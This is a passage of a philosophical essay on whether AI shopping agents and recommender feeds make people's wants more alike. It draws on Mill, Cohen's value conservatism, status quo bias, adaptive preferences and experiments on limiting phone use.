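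Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and sent AI agents to buy from it. They counted how often the agents chose each product to estimate its market share if people left all their shopping to AI. In some cases the agents' purchases concentrated on a few products. But agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced very different market shares from the same selection of goods.

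The effect on a whole population would therefore depend partly on how many different agents people use. Suppose three agents each always buy a different brand of toothpaste, and each has a third of the customers. Each brand then gets a third of the sales. If everyone switches to one agent, its brand gets all the sales, although nobody's taste has changed. The three models in the experiment are now old, and their successors may choose differently.

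Allouah and colleagues measured what agents bought, not what the people those agents might represent would have wanted. The economic model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* does include consumers' preferences, but consumers differ only in how much they will pay for a better product. The model has three products of different quality, and no consumer can prefer the cheapest for a personal reason, such as a smell that reminds them of home.

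A shopping agent could still follow that preference if its user told it to buy only that brand. It has the most freedom to substitute when the user just asks it to order more soap.

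## Is anything lost if people want similar or interchangeable things?

Someone who asks a shopping agent for more soap probably loses nothing if it buys a different brand from last time, or the brand that everybody else buys. Critics of platforms think people lose more with music, films and partners. Everyone wanting the same song is a different problem from nobody minding which song they get, so critics need a separate argument for each.

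### Wanting the same things

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill complained that people of every class now "read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". He blamed schooling, commerce, easier travel and above all the power of public opinion. He thought people's preferences had become alike, as well as their choices. It no longer occurred to them to want anything except what was customary, so they had no contrary inclinations to suppress.

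Mill gives several reasons to regret people wanting similar things. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good, so a society needs what he calls "experiments of living". People also differ, and a life that suits one person may crush another. Mill points out that a man can't get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thinks a life is harder to fit. Finally, judgement, like a muscle, improves with use, so people who merely copy others get no practice at choosing, even if what they copy is good.

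Mill's point about boots seems to favour a good recommender, which can search an enormous warehouse for a pair that fits. But his point about exercise counts against it, because the listener does little of the choosing. Mill could therefore object to a feed even if it gave everyone different music.

Mill's case for experiments in living doesn't require everybody to be different. He thought only a few people would find better ways to live, and others would then learn from them. If most listeners became more alike while a few kept making strange music that the rest could find, the experiments would continue. They would stop if new styles never reached a first audience, even if the average overlap between listeners stayed the same. Mill was also writing about whole lives, and two people with identical playlists can differ in work, religion and politics.

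Shared tastes have benefits too. Strangers can sing together at a wedding if they know the same songs, and people enjoy a film more when they can talk about it afterwards. Tastes may also grow alike because more people have access to something good. If a public library opens in a village where only the doctor's family read novels, the villagers' reading will overlap more, and hardly anyone would call that a loss. Mill himself accepted that education gives people access to a common stock of facts and sentiments.

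People don't need identical tastes to get these benefits. Suppose two friends each love 50 songs and have ten in common. They share only one ninth of the 90 songs they love between them, but ten are plenty for a car journey, and each friend can introduce the other to 40 more. If they shared all 50, they would have nothing to introduce. Mill valued this kind of difference because meeting someone unlike ourselves can show us what we lack.

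### Giving up one thing for a better one

G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who wouldn't exchange his old eraser, argues in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He was a socialist, and his conservatism concerned valuable things rather than party politics.

Cohen argues, roughly, that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one values the first only for its beauty. But if the statue is valuable in itself, it deserves to be cherished, and nobody can sincerely decide to cherish something only until a better one comes along. So we have a reason to keep the statue even if we could replace it with a better one. He adds that people have a further reason to keep things they have a special relationship with.

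These reasons can be outweighed. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) imagine a family whose dog, Jessie, is old and arthritic. A friend offers them a livelier and cuter puppy. On Cohen's view, the offer isn't a good enough reason to put Jessie down. It might be right to put Jessie down if the dog were blind, deaf and in pain, but the family should still regret the loss. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias.

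Pugh and colleagues suspect that history explains much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. Most people would be horrified if someone destroyed Michelangelo's *David* to make a better statue. They would mind less if Michelangelo had just finished a statue and wanted to reuse its material for a better one. Sass adds in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who care only about producing the most value can also explain many of these cases, by counting a thing's history as part of its value.

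Cohen's argument applies to only some of what platforms do. The statue is destroyed, but when a listener moves on to another album, the first usually stays in the catalogue. The argument is more relevant when the old thing disappears, as GPT-4o did from ChatGPT's menu. It also concerns giving up something a person already has, rather than choosing not to get it. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop where Cohen spoke, discusses this difference. Someone might happily choose a Picasso over a Tintoretto, but if they already owned the Tintoretto, they might be reluctant to trade it for the Picasso. Similarly, someone who has never heard Brian Eno has no attachment to his music to lose when Spotify plays a stock track instead.

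Even where the argument applies, it may not succeed. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but denies that this always gives us a reason to preserve them. A person who lost one of Princess Diana's dresses but gained another might have little to regret, even if they never thought of either dress as a mere container for value. The same goes for someone who accepts another of their great-grandmother's brooches. Nebel also argues that nobody has a reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. The same is probably true of much background music.

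### Bias or privilege?

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its classic drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Nebel (2015) recounts in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that Americans objected to losing the old formula, not to the taste of the new one, and the company brought the old one back. Economists call this status quo bias, a tendency to prefer something because one already has it. In experiments, people even tend to prefer a car colour that researchers have arbitrarily presented as the current one. The philosopher Peter Singer suspected that Cohen's examples reveal only human biases.

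Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect irrational bias. Under this test, someone who opposes a change in one direction and would also oppose a change in the opposite direction should explain why the present position is better than both. A listener who wouldn't exchange her favourite album for a slightly better or slightly worse one can hardly claim that hers is the best. But on Cohen's principle she doesn't need to, because in either exchange she would lose a valuable thing that she already has. Nebel uses this kind of reply to show that a preference for the status quo can be rational if Cohen is right, but doesn't claim to have proved that he is.

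Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead accepts that the preference comes from human psychology and argues that it is worth having. Breaking an attachment hurts, and someone who is always looking for a better home or spouse may be less happy than someone content with what they have, even if the search often succeeds. This answers the charge of bias more convincingly, but it makes the case for attachment depend on how people's lives go. If people with few attachments turned out to be just as content, they would have little reason to form more.

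Others see attachment as a privilege. One of Cohen's main examples was All Souls, a wealthy Oxford college whose character he wanted to preserve. Harry (2007) recommended an earlier version of the essay in *The Truth in Conservatism*, on the blog Crooked Timber, and a commenter pointed out that the college's cherished independence depended on its investments ("it lives on rents"). McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, argues that Cohen's conservatism also conflicts with his egalitarianism, which aimed to remove inequalities due to luck.

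This objection is strongest when the attachment harms other people, as when residents keep out a cheap supermarket to save a delicatessen that only they can afford. It is much weaker against attachment in general, because people with little money also treasure wedding dresses and children's drawings.

### The benefits of easy substitution

If customers are willing to switch, sellers have less power to raise prices. Suppose a company makes soap for £1 a bar and sells it to 100 people for £2, earning £100. If it raises the price to £3 and only 20 customers leave, it earns £160. If 70 leave, it earns only £60, so it has a reason to keep the price at £2. Devoted customers benefit too, because they pay the same price as everyone else.

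People who are willing to switch are also less dependent on one company or person. A Replika user who is attached to one companion has to put up with whatever its maker does, while someone who only wants a pleasant chat can go elsewhere. Weaker attachment could also help someone leave an abusive partner, and Pugh and colleagues mention the possibility of drugs that weaken love in such relationships.

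Accepting substitutes easily can also spare people grief, but how good that is depends on what they have lost. Nebel uses the example of the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's animals and children, then gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. Job could reasonably feel that the new animals made up for the old ones. If he felt the same way about the children, he would suffer less, but probably because he had never loved the first ones as a parent should.

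### Wanting what is on offer

People often come to want what they can get, and philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen's examples are a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife, who may adjust their wants to cope. In a milder example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer, fails, and teaches herself to prefer painting. Dorsey doubts that her new preference makes a painter's life better for her than a dancer's. But the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that adapting can be healthy, as when a short child gives up hope of becoming the world's best basketball player.

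Nebel thinks it matters whether people have good reason to want the thing itself. Domination is bad for a housewife even if she has come to prefer it, but a life spent painting can be good. By this standard, few of the tastes a music service encourages are worrying, since there is nothing bad about enjoying ambient music.

A taste can still be adaptive in a way the listener would regret, for example if she sticks to pop songs only because she has rarely heard anything else. Unlike the housewife, she could look for an alternative today if she knew what to search for.

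### Feeds compared with parents, radio and shops

Nobody forms their wants alone. Brown argues that people partly discover who they are through advice from friends and relatives, and that a feed can help in a similar way. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after noticing that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A critic who claims that feeds are worse than older influences needs to explain how feeds differ from them.

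One possible harm is that the influence is secret. If a friend tells you to take a job, you can ask why, but a feed usually gives no useful explanation, and even its engineers may not know which patterns it used. In Brown's example, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives. But the posts may have appeared only because of where she lives. Shops also don't explain why one brand is at eye level, and parents influence children who are too young to notice, but secrecy is still a good reason to want explanations.

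The scale of a platform's influence matters more for how alike people's wants become than for autonomy, which is people's ability to live by wants they endorse. One change to a ranking formula can affect everyone who uses a platform, while a million pairs of parents influence their children in a million different ways. Newspapers and radio also reached huge audiences. But a want is no less a person's own because many others acquired it in the same way.

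A profit motive distinguishes feeds from most parents, but not from shops or commercial radio. An influence without a profit motive is not necessarily good, either. Brown, for example, imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter.

A child is far less able to leave home than an adult is to close an app, though closing it can still be difficult. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many people evidently wanted to use their phones less but needed help to do it.

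Each of these features is found in some older influence, so feeds differ only in degree. But a combination can be worse than any one feature alone. Brown discusses a leaked Facebook strategy document, according to which the company could detect when young people felt "defeated" or "useless". A shop assistant might notice that one customer was miserable and sell her something she didn't need, but a platform could do this to millions of people at once, without any of them knowing why they saw the advertisement.

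### If users are satisfied

Suppose a user knows all this and says she is happy with her feed. A critic who calls her wants degraded seems to claim to know better than she does what is good for her. Mill thought that a sensible adult's way of living is best for them simply "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't best in itself.

A critic can't dismiss someone's tastes merely because a platform formed them, since something formed the critic's tastes too. Kyle Chayka discovered Coltrane through a radio station, so if outside influence discredits a fan's love of Sabrina Carpenter, it also discredits his love of Coltrane. Critics can be badly wrong about what is worth enjoying, as Adorno arguably was about jazz. They also don't bear the losses their reforms cause. Someone who comes home exhausted and watches ten cooking videos loses a real pleasure if a reformer replaces the videos with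 lectures.

Mill would distinguish criticising a want from overriding it. He thought many of his contemporaries had let their own natures wither, but he didn't think this gave anyone the right to run their lives. His distinction protects platform users from interference, but anyone who criticises their wants still has to explain what is wrong with them.

The best ground for criticising a feed is the user's own considered judgement, meaning what she would want from it if she understood how it worked, had tried some alternatives and had time to think. The critic then holds the feed to her standard instead of his own. The people who limited their phone use had made such a judgement, or something close to it. The readers who felt better off with articles chosen to match their ideal preferences had too, even though they enjoyed those articles less. Brown suggests that recommenders should ask people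 what they want to see and explain why they are seeing it, which would avoid imposing anyone else's taste on them.

But people's stated ideals aren't always their own either. Mill complained that his contemporaries asked what suited their position instead of what they preferred. A woman may say she would ideally read more about pensions only because she thinks respectable people do. Sen's housewife might endorse her situation after careful thought if she had never known another. What people say they want is therefore better evidence after they have lived with an alternative for a while.

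Critics who appeal to people's considered judgements must also accept the judgements they don't like. If a listener has explored other music and is still content with any quiet jazz at dinner, these critics have no ground for calling her desire degraded. But her judgement doesn't settle whether it matters that everyone else listens to the same jazz, because when nobody experiments, other people also lose the chance to learn from the results.
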